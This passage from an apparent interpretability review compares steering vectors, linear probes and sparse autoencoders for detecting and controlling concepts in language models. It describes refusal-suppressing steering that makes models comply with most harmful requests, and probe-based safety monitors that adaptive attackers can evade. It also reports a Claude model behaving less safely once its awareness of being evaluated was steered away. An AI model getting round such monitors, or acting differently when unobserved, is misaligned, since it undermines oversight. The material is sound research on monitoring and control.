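Part of the variation depended on how the answers were labelled. In one dataset the vector worked better when the trait answer was "B", in another when it was "A", and there were similar differences between "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels, so unlike formal tone, they should have cancelled out of the mean difference. The steering formula's α(v·wⱼ) is also the same for every input, so the difference must arise in later layers, where the effect of a shift depends on what else the activation contains.

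They also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the average effect was weaker. Vectors transferred better between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people usually want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not already show.

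Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 datasets of the same type on the Llama model. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences of individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations separated well along the steering vector. Braun argues that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. But even if the behaviour does have a single direction, the pair differences could also point in different directions because each pair differs in many unrelated features.

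### Which measurements predict success

Bhattarai and Alhanai, in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (September 2026), repeated this kind of comparison on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They used 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and the same slope to measure steerability. For each dataset and layer, they asked whether statistics of the activations used to compute a vector could predict how well it would steer the model.

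The best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups. Mean alignment, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual pair differences, predicted nearly as well. Manifold capacity, which reflects how few dimensions are enough to keep the two groups separable, was less informative. Intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the pair differences occupy, was of little use.

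| Measurement | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Rank correlation with recovery of the true direction, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.42 |

Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, and 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Vector length may explain some of this correlation because it affects both measures. Steerability is the slope per multiple of the *raw* vector, so each multiple of a longer vector is a larger step, and the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio is the vector's squared length. But length can't be the whole explanation, because mean alignment does not depend on length and predicts steerability almost as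 well.

The last column of the table comes from an experiment with artificial activations. Bhattarai and Alhanai generated up to 100 times as many overlapping features as dimensions, with 20 to 120 background features present in each example. One target feature was stronger, on average, in the positive examples than in the negative ones. They computed the mean difference from 400 pairs and compared it with the target's known direction. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked the cosine between the two. It correlated only modestly with the number of features present (−0.33) and hardly at all with the largest overlap between any two features (−0.01). They take this as evidence that the ratio predicts steering because it indicates whether the vector points in the right direction. The experiment also bears on Braun's explanation. Every feature is linear by construction, yet the pairs agree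 well in some settings and badly in others, so poor agreement is not in itself a sign of a non-linear representation.

However, the experiment leaves out the contamination problem, because the background features are equally common in both groups. The mean difference can therefore miss the target only by chance. The squared cosine is then roughly 1 − 1/(n × SNR), where n is the number of pairs and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, so we should expect a strong correlation between the cosine and the SNR.

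When a steering vector is contaminated by another feature, a higher signal-to-noise ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the vector is closer to the concept. In the formal-tone example, the unwanted half unit of tone increases the squared length of the mean difference from 1 to 1.25. This raises the signal-to-noise ratio but lowers the cosine with the concept from 1 to 0.89. A high ratio is good evidence that a vector is not mostly noise, but it can't establish that the vector contains only the named concept. Steerability has the same limitation, since it measures only movement towards the trait answer. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that their results are correlational, come only from multiple-choice questions and include no test of fluency or of performance on other tasks.

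### Activations that no prompt produces

A steering vector might work reliably and still put the model into a state that it never enters on its own. Mishra and colleagues prove a version of this claim, showing that with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the activation that steering produces. In mathematical terms, the map from prompts to activations is not surjective, and steering lands on points that the map misses.

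The proof first compares one steered activation with the ordinary activation from some other prompt. The squared distance between them is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero, so the two activations match with probability zero. A model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many prompts, so the probability that the steered activation matches the ordinary activation from any of them is also zero.

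The randomness is in the model's initial weights, and an earlier result by Nikolaou and co-authors extends the argument to trained models. The theorem covers random steering vectors, mean-difference vectors, and vectors that an adversary has chosen to match some prompt at one token. In the last case, the activations diverge at the next token.

The theorem assumes that the model's activation function is real-analytic, which is true of GELU and tanh but not ReLU. It also assumes that the contrast prompts vary in length and in their tokens, which they nearly always do. It ignores quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory, although a test on one quantized model gave results similar to those from the other models.

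The theorem's most important limitation is that it concerns only exact equality. Adding a random vector a billionth of the usual size would also move the activation away from every point a prompt can reach, without noticeably changing the output. Whether a steered activation is abnormal in a way that matters depends on how far it is from ordinary ones. Mishra and colleagues leave the theory of near matches to future work, but their experiments measure distances.

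In one experiment, they used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for all ten prompts, with every vector and all three models. The tokens whose activations came closest usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced the ordinary, unsteered reply. Because this search considers only prompts of the same length, they also tried longer ones, with up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test question. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

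A model can therefore give the same kind of answer from quite different internal states, and the theorem does not rule out a prompt that produces the same *text* as steering. When the prompt contained a steered reply, the small Llama model could copy it word for word, but its activations still did not match those produced by steering.

For this reason, success at steering is a weak guide to what prompts can do. Mishra and colleagues compared a vector that suppresses refusal with forcing the reply to begin with the word "Here". Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with about 4 percent of harmful requests normally, 93 percent with the forced opening and 99 percent under steering. A version of the model with extra training against manipulated activations complied with none normally or with the forced opening, but with 91 percent under steering. That 91 percent is a real risk for an open model, because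 anyone who can download the weights can steer it, but it is weak evidence of what users can do with prompts alone.

The distinction also matters when researchers use steering to predict how a model would behave in ordinary use. Mishra and colleagues mention tests in which Anthropic steered a Claude model to suppress its recognition that it was being evaluated. Unsafe behaviour increased, with a misalignment rate of 8 percent in one trial. This result is informative about deployment if the steered activations resemble those of a model that has not recognised a test. Otherwise, some of the unsafe replies may be side effects of the vector. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much a disturbance of that size changes behaviour by itself. It would not detect the contribution of features that overlap with evaluation awareness, because random vectors have no special overlap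 with those features.

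## Do probes detect concepts better than sparse autoencoders do?

Detection methods are easier to compare than steering methods because they don't change the model's activations. Researchers can give a probe and a sparse autoencoder the same activations and labels, then see which classifies new texts better. The earlier calculations show why a probe can work without separated features, but they don't show whether it works as well as a classifier that has them.

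In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 113 datasets. They did this partly because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. They argued that if SAEs extract the model's concepts, SAEs should improve performance on some practical task, and probing seemed a likely one.

### The comparison on 113 datasets

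Each dataset asks a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether one sentence follows from another. The team ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and recorded the activation at the last token of each. They used layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. They used publicly released SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents. The team repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

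To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to only those. Five baseline methods used the raw activation without first separating it into features. They were logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

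Each classifier's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

When researchers try many methods, the one with the best test score often got that score partly by luck. To avoid this problem, the team used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUROC on separate validation data, then looked at its test score. They did this once with the five baselines and again with SAE probes added. The change in test score measures what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that SAEs first appeared to win on some noisy datasets, but the advantage disappeared once they chose the method without seeing the test scores.

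With plenty of data and balanced classes, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This was expected because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its latents carry less information than the activations. The team expected SAEs to make up for this loss when a probe is hard to train.

### Four conditions that should have favoured SAEs

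An ordinary probe has thousands of weights, so it might fit noise if its training set is small or mislabelled. An SAE has already learned its directions from a lot of unlabelled text, so if one of its latents corresponds to the concept, a few labels should be enough to find it. That latent should also keep working on different kinds of text, whereas an ordinary probe may rely on incidental features of its training texts.

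| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | best method, with and without SAE probes available | no gain from SAEs |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | best method, with and without SAE probes available | no gain from SAEs |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe worse |
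| Shifted data | translated, altered or more extreme test texts, 8 datasets | logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe worse |

The team compared the methods directly in the last two conditions because the validation data would have been a poor guide to the test data. The quiver procedure is slightly unfair to SAEs, since adding more methods creates more chances to choose one that did well by luck on the validation data. But SAE probes also had lower average scores than logistic regression when the team compared the two directly.

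The additive model may explain why the first three conditions hurt an ordinary probe less than you would expect from its number of weights. At a width of 4,096, with 100 random background features in every text, as in the steering calculation, a mean-difference direction contains a large chance component, but this component overlaps only weakly with the features of a new text. Based on the variances, the expected AUROC is about 0.62 with one example per class, 0.84 with ten and above 0.99 with a hundred.

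Flipping a quarter of the labels halves the concept's contribution to the direction, which has the same effect as keeping only a quarter of the examples. A training set of 50 positive and 950 negative examples is about as good as one with 95 of each. So an SAE has little to improve unless the data are very scarce or nearly half the labels are wrong. Real concepts are more complicated than this, and some of the 113 tasks were hard for every method.

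Probes trained on only a few examples have room for improvement, but an SAE probe also needs labels to choose its latents. One of the SAEs had about 114 active latents per token. Given one positive and one negative example, most of the latents active on only one of them will reflect some difference between the texts other than the concept.

### A latent that was narrower than its name

The result on shifted data needs a different explanation, so the team examined individual latents. One dataset asks whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent, which an automatic labelling method had described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. The team had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

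They also tested whether the SAE probes used irrelevant latents. For three of the shifted datasets, they took the eight latents with the largest mean differences and asked another language model to rank them by relevance, based on their descriptions. Dropping the less relevant latents raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, and didn't help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so the main problem was that even the relevant latents did not generalize to the shifted data.

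It is less clear how far this counts against SAEs in general. One commenter on the *Takeaways* post argued that even an ideal SAE, with one perfectly aligned latent per feature, might do worse than an ordinary probe. The model may have no feature at layer 20 for "the second sentence follows from the first", or may spread the concept over hundreds of features. An ordinary probe can combine all weakly related directions, while an SAE probe can use only 16 or 128 latents. A reply conceded that using one layer for every task might favour ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted it made a big difference. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that a basis of the model's "true" features might offer only a mild advantage. So the comparison is good evidence about which tool to use for detection, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs have found real features.

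### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a more practical task, detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. Some of these prompts contained a *jailbreak*, which is wording designed to get past a model's refusals.

Their training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also made some requests harmless while keeping the alarming text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The shifted test set used other datasets, other jailbreaks and other harmless transformations, such as asking for the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples and the shifted test set had 3,850. The model was the chat version of Gemma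 2 9B.

A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the shifted set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

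A second experiment explains some of the gap. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's *reconstructions* of the activations instead of on the activations themselves. This lowered performance by only 0.002 on test data of the same kind as the training data, but by 0.048 on the shifted set, or 0.039 with an SAE that had received the extra training. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered mainly when the texts changed. A probe on the reconstructions can use every latent, so this part of the gap can't be due to selecting too few latents.

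The linear probe was almost perfect, so an SAE could at best have tied with it, and the test is better at revealing SAEs' weaknesses than their advantages. Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the SAE's weakness. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe's direction is a blend of many features. Or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. If the direction is a blend, the probe's accuracy strongly supports the modest claim for the shortcut, even though the strong claim is false.

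The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, citing this result and other groups' negative findings on probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge. They suggested that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but still expected them to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

One reason for keeping SAEs was that one had improved this experiment. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe's excellent score partly reflects data cleaning done with an SAE.

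Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They then found that an ordinary probe could also have revealed it. When they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE made the flaw easier to notice because its latents already had descriptions.

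SAEs did better than probes in one case where the labels were faulty. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single SAE latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote far more often than logistic regression did. The logistic regression had been trained on the faulty labels, while the SAE learned the latent's direction without labels. Random labelling errors partly cancel out in a large dataset, but a probe will learn to repeat systematic ones.

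### Studies in which SAEs did better

Some earlier results favoured SAEs. Bricken and co-authors at Anthropic (2024) found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. Gallifant and co-authors (2025) reported that SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets. Both teams *pooled* the latents, combining each latent's strengths over all the tokens of a text instead of using only the last one. This helps when the evidence is scattered through the text.

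Whether the advantage comes from the SAE or from the pooling depends on which operations the baseline can use. Bricken and co-authors gave their baseline the maximum of each activation coordinate over all tokens. Although this treats coordinates the same way as SAE latents, it can hide the presence of a concept, because a coordinate usually has no meaning of its own. Suppose the concept's readout is the first coordinate minus the second, and a text has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The concept is present at the first token, where the readout is 1, but the coordinate-wise maximum is (1, 1), which has a readout of 0. Taking the maximum of each latent avoids this problem if the latents already correspond to separate features.

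Kantamneni and colleagues found that how often SAE probes win depends on the baseline. Using only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. On a random sample of 60 datasets, SAE probes pooled across tokens beat last-token baselines 19.6 percent of the time. That fell to 8.7 percent when the team added a baseline that learns one vector to weight the tokens and another to score them.

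Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review this dispute in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They note that Gallifant and co-authors compared their SAE classifiers with last-token baselines, so the choice of baseline is an obvious possible cause of the disagreement. The use of pooling can't by itself explain it, because both sides examined pooling. Attributing the disagreement to the baseline would require repeating the comparison with the same model, data, latents and classifier.

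Two other differences are worth checking. Gallifant and co-authors converted each latent to on or off, which made results worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it. Gallifant and co-authors also used all the latents instead of selecting the best few. That could matter, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that scores on almost all datasets rose as they allowed more latents. However, a classifier that uses thousands of latents loses much of the simplicity that was supposed to make SAE probes robust and easy to interpret.

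An ordinary probe is therefore the better default for a concept that someone has already named and labelled. Shi and colleagues report the same ranking from the detection half of the benchmark by Wu and co-authors, which covers 500 concepts. SAEs do better on particular datasets, but no study here gives a reliable way to predict which ones.

### Probes in deployed monitoring

An AUROC near 1 on a research dataset does not guarantee a useful monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes what Google DeepMind had to change before using probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their work informed monitors that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

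Probes are appealing mainly because they cost little to run. Checking every conversation with a second language model of similar size could double the cost of running the system, but a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. The team's best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They were more accurate than the smaller Flash Lite.

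The best arrangement used the probe to decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its error was lower than either method's alone, although the error bars were wide. In another comparison, a combined system beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Error here is a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms, with most of the weight on false alarms for ordinary harmless requests.

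Long prompts were a major difficulty because a standard linear probe averages its scores over all tokens. If a 100-token request for malware sits in a 100,000-token prompt, and its tokens score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is only 0.001. Probes that learn how much weight to give each token did better in earlier work, but they raised too many false alarms on long prompts. The team solved this by using the highest score anywhere in the prompt, or the highest average over a window of ten tokens. Training on long prompts would also have worked, but it would have made training cost more than ten times as much.

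These probes are more elaborate than a single direction because they first pass each activation through a small neural network, but they still ignore superposition.

Generalising broadly to other kinds of shifted data required varied training data as well as better architectures, and even then jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained partly unsolved. The new methods also did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor. The team cites work arguing that preventing such attacks may be impossible.

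### Detection rates and false alarms

A monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, so its users need to know how many cases it catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Gao (2026) measured this in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* for monitors of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The monitors in the table combined activations with other observable information.

| Benchmark | AUROC | Caught when the false-alarm budget is 5% | Caught when it is 10% |
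|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| LASR refusal prediction | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |

The monitor with the higher AUROC caught a smaller share of cases at both false-alarm targets. On AgentDojo, another agent benchmark, a monitor based on average activations had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5 percent target. Both results are possible because the AUROC can be as high as 0.95 even when 5 percent of the harmless cases score higher than every harmful one. Thresholds that Gao had set for 10 percent false alarms on this benchmark produced between 18.7 and 20 percent. Gao treats the AgentDojo results as inconclusive because the test had fewer positive cases than the 40 the study had required in advance.

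A monitor also has many chances to raise a false alarm when it checks each step an agent takes. If each step of a harmless task has an independent 5 percent chance of triggering an alarm, a task with 20 steps has a 64 percent chance of triggering at least one. The risk grows in the same way when a probe uses the highest score in a long prompt. When real attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is much lower, as in the earlier example of a concept that occurs once in 10,000 inputs.

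A threshold can also go out of date. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that when developers kept the old probe and threshold, ordinary model updates changed the false-alarm rate but hardly moved the AUROC. For example, suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a normal distribution and the threshold allows 1 percent false alarms. If an update raises all scores by half a standard deviation, the ranking stays the same, but the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4 percent. In the paper's tests, checking the AUROC after an update missed most of the failures, while estimating the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them.

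Small numerical differences matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that a probe trained on prompts at one batch size and numerical precision can run at different settings. But if the probe runs on text the model is generating, those settings can change the text and therefore the probe's result.

Changing the kind of text can worsen a probe's performance much more, even with the same model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes trained on one set of mathematics problems, MATH, had an AUROC of 0.63 on another, GSM8K. Probes that describe each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples reached 0.75. The same change made little difference on average for probes that detect harmful content.

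### Which failures could superposition explain?

Several of these failures would occur even if every feature had its own perpendicular direction. Averaging over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful passage no matter how the model stores its features. A fixed threshold fails whenever the scores of harmless inputs shift. A model update might shift them by changing how features overlap, but recalibrating on harmless prompts fixes the threshold whatever the cause. Requests for help defending a computer system resemble requests for help attacking one, so a probe for attacks needs training examples that distinguish the two.

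Interference is a more plausible cause of false alarms when a probe scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token. In the earlier idealised model with 100 active features and a width of 4,096, about 0.07 percent of readings exceeded the threshold when the concept was absent. That would be about 70 tokens in a harmless prompt of 100,000, so nearly every long prompt would trigger an alarm. Raising the threshold helps, as does averaging over short windows if the interference varies from token to token. But some tokens may also score highly because, out of context, they resemble an attack.

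Failures on shifted data are the hardest to explain. The training data may be contaminated, as DeepMind's early data was by question marks, a problem unrelated to superposition. Or the probe may overlap with a feature that was absent from training, like the dog feature in the earlier example.

These two causes affect a linear probe differently. Standard training with a penalty on large weights gives the probe no weight along directions at right angles to all its training activations. So if a cyberattack probe responds to chemistry, and chemistry never appeared in its training texts, the chemistry activations must overlap with the training activations. The overlap could come from superposition, or from ordinary features that chemistry texts may share with the attack examples, such as technical vocabulary. A researcher could test for shared vocabulary by adding harmless technical texts on other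 subjects to the training data. If the probe then stopped responding to chemistry, shared vocabulary would be the more likely explanation.

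## Do steering vectors control models better than separated features do?

A direction that detects a concept well may steer it badly, so the results for probes don't show which method gives better control. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts, using two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

The concepts should have suited SAEs, because Wu and colleagues took them from descriptions that language models had written for the latents of Google's public SAEs. Each concept therefore came with a latent that supposedly represented it. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers to ordinary instructions that each included the concept. The unsteered Gemma model wrote another 72 answers, which served as negative examples. The detection test added harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.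 For a concept about rivers, a harder negative might mention a bank that lends money.

The steering test measured how well each method could make the model include a given concept in its answers to instructions that didn't ask for it. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0. For each concept, the team tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then reported the best strength's score on five other instructions.

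| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Steering by prompting means telling the model in words to include the concept. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes the model with little compute by training small additions to its weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction per concept from the labelled examples. It trains each direction to detect the concept and, when added to the activations, to make the positive answers more probable.

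Mean-difference vectors steered better than SAE latents, but both did badly, and the lead was modest and uneven. At layer 20 of the larger model, mean-difference vectors scored 0.322 and SAE latents scored 0.191, while at layer 31 they scored 0.158 and 0.140. Compared concept by concept, with ties counted as half a win, mean-difference vectors won 58.7 percent of the time according to the paper's table and 61.6 percent according to its text.

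ReFT-r1 is better evidence that steering can ignore superposition, since it scored more than three times as high as the SAE latents. It still scored well below prompting, so prompting is the better choice for someone who only wants a model to talk about a topic such as baseball.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. We would expect this if its weights partly cancel interference, like those of the French probe, which contained a negative dog component. ReFT-r1 did well at both, so a single direction can both detect and steer if researchers train it for both.

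The label-chosen latents are the most informative case. Wu and colleagues picked, for each concept, the latent that best separated the positive and negative training examples. This closed about 90 percent of the gap in detection between SAE latents and the mean difference, which suggests that many of the original descriptions were wrong or imprecise. But it did nothing for steering. (The detection scores need some caution too, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.)

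In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared an overlapping set of methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. They used 210 open-ended prompts that left room for a change of topic, such as the introduction to a haiku, and compared methods by how far they moved the activations. The logit lens, which uses the directions that the model's final layer assigns to individual tokens, was generally the most successful method for simple, concrete topics. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that probes and steering vectors did worse because they had learned spurious correlations, and SAEs because their latents were often mislabelled. All these interventions tended to make the text less coherent, and prompting again did better.

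### Were the latents badly chosen?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers should not choose a latent for steering based on the texts that activate it, because a latent can respond to a concept without making the model write about it. One latent was active on the word "primary". Strengthening it slightly had no visible effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Strengthening another latent, whose direction promoted the word "hair", produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

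Their *output score* measures this difference. They list the 20 tokens that the latent's direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output. Then they run the model on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), strengthen the latent, and check how probable the highest-ranked of those tokens is. This takes one run per latent and no labels. Dropping latents that scored below 0.01 removed about 60 percent of a random sample from every layer. The remaining latents were better at getting the model to produce their tokens, whereas removing the same number at random made no significant difference.

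They then reran the steering half of AxBench on the 9B model with the output score as a filter.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference, Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |

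Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the published SAE scores, but part of the gain came from rerunning the test, before any filtering. At layer 31, the rerun accounted for about three quarters of the gain. They attribute the higher starting scores to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge, and they also used a different judge model.

The way Arad and colleagues average scores may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of each answer's three scores, then average across answers. Arad and colleagues first average each score over a concept's five test answers, then take the harmonic mean. This order can raise the overall score but never lower it. Suppose one of two fluent answers includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and the other follows the instruction but omits the concept. Each answer has a harmonic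 mean of 0, so Wu and colleagues' method gives 0. Averaging first gives 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and the harmonic mean of these is 1.2.

The filtered scores cover only concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the scores for the mean difference and ReFT-r1 cover all concepts. A concept with obvious vocabulary, like hair, may be easier for every method, so the scores of 0.470 and 0.401 at layer 31 are not directly comparable. Still, the filter nearly doubled the score at layer 20 within the rerun, so AxBench probably understated what well-chosen latents can do.

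In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed the labels instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each pair of latent and tag, they measured how well they could predict the tag from the share of a post's tokens that activated the latent. They discarded latents with a low output score and tags with too few posts, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs.

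On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, but below prompting. Selecting latents without the output score made only a modest difference. This is surprising because Arad and colleagues found that a latent's activity is a poor predictor of its usefulness for steering, and because AxBench's label-chosen latents failed. One likely reason is that Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, while AxBench required a latent for every concept on its list.

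Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts may also have been easier. Prompting scored higher with the forum tags than with the original descriptions, but they took the LoRA score from AxBench without training LoRA on the new tags. They argue that simpler labels can't explain the whole improvement, because their latents came close to prompting on the concept score, whereas latents with the original descriptions did not. This is a reasonable argument that the latents influence their labelled topics, but it doesn't show whether a mean-difference vector for the same tags would have worked better.

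### Does choosing latents with labels concede the point?

SAEs were attractive partly because people could steer with a concept without first collecting examples of it. Jørgensen and Hansen's method loses this advantage because it uses tagged posts to identify latents. Anyone with enough tagged posts to identify a baseball latent could also subtract the average activation on posts without the tag from the average on posts with it, and get a steering vector without an SAE.

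Separated features could still get better results from the same labels, which was also the hope behind SAE probes. The labelled examples don't change a latent's direction, so that direction can't come to include an incidental difference between the groups, such as formal tone, although the researcher might pick the wrong latent. AxBench tested both methods with the same 144 examples, and the mean difference scored higher than the latents, 0.239 to 0.157. A better rule for choosing latents might reverse that result.

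The more serious concession is that both replies to AxBench look for latents that steer well and report results for whichever concepts those latents represent. Someone who wants to make a model less flattering needs a direction for flattery, whether or not the SAE has a good latent for it. The replies support the claim that *some* latents steer a model's behaviour well. They are weaker evidence that an SAE will have such a latent for a concept chosen in advance, which is what steering vectors are for. Arad and colleagues' filter needs no labels, but it has the same limitation.

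Labelled examples are also cheap when a language model can write them. Wu and colleagues put the cost at about $0.008 per concept and released mean-difference and ReFT-r1 directions for 16,000 concepts. They also trained a network to predict a ReFT-r1 direction from a written description of the concept. On concepts left out of its training, the predicted directions scored 0.466 at layer 20 of the larger model, compared with 0.630 for directions trained on examples and 0.191 for SAE latents. The network needs no labelled examples for a new concept, but training it required them for thousands of others.

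### Combining the two methods

Researchers can also use an SAE to clean a steering vector. In the earlier example, formal tone contaminated the mean difference. If the SAE has one latent for the concept and another for tone, they can compare the latents' average strengths in the two groups, drop the tone latent and add up the directions of the others. Like better contrast data, this removes the contamination but not the overlap, though it doesn't require new prompts.

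Cleaning can also discard part of a concept, because SAEs often split one concept among several latents and keeping only the few with the strongest statistical link to it may leave out the rest. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents purely by such statistics did not give the best steering across several methods and tasks. Latents whose directions were close to a probe's direction steered about as well as the top-ranked ones. The paper proposes adding these neighbours to the selection, so that a probe trained without separating any features helps to decide which separated features belong together.

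*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) converts probes into steering vectors. It trains nine SAEs on a 35-billion-parameter model, using 200 million tokens for each, and passes probe vectors through the SAE's decoder, which holds the latents' directions. This was worth trying because AxBench's probes steered so badly. But the paper's finding, according to its subtitle, is "One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits". If vectors intended for five traits mostly move a model along one axis, the SAE has not given users separate control of those traits.

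### Do separated features cause fewer off-target effects?

In theory, the main reason to steer with separated features is that they should disturb less of the model's other behaviour. The additive picture supports only part of this. A latent that matches one feature exactly avoids contamination from the contrast data, but its direction overlaps with other features as much as a perfect mean-difference vector does. Unlike a steering vector, though, an SAE gives its user a list of nearby directions to check.

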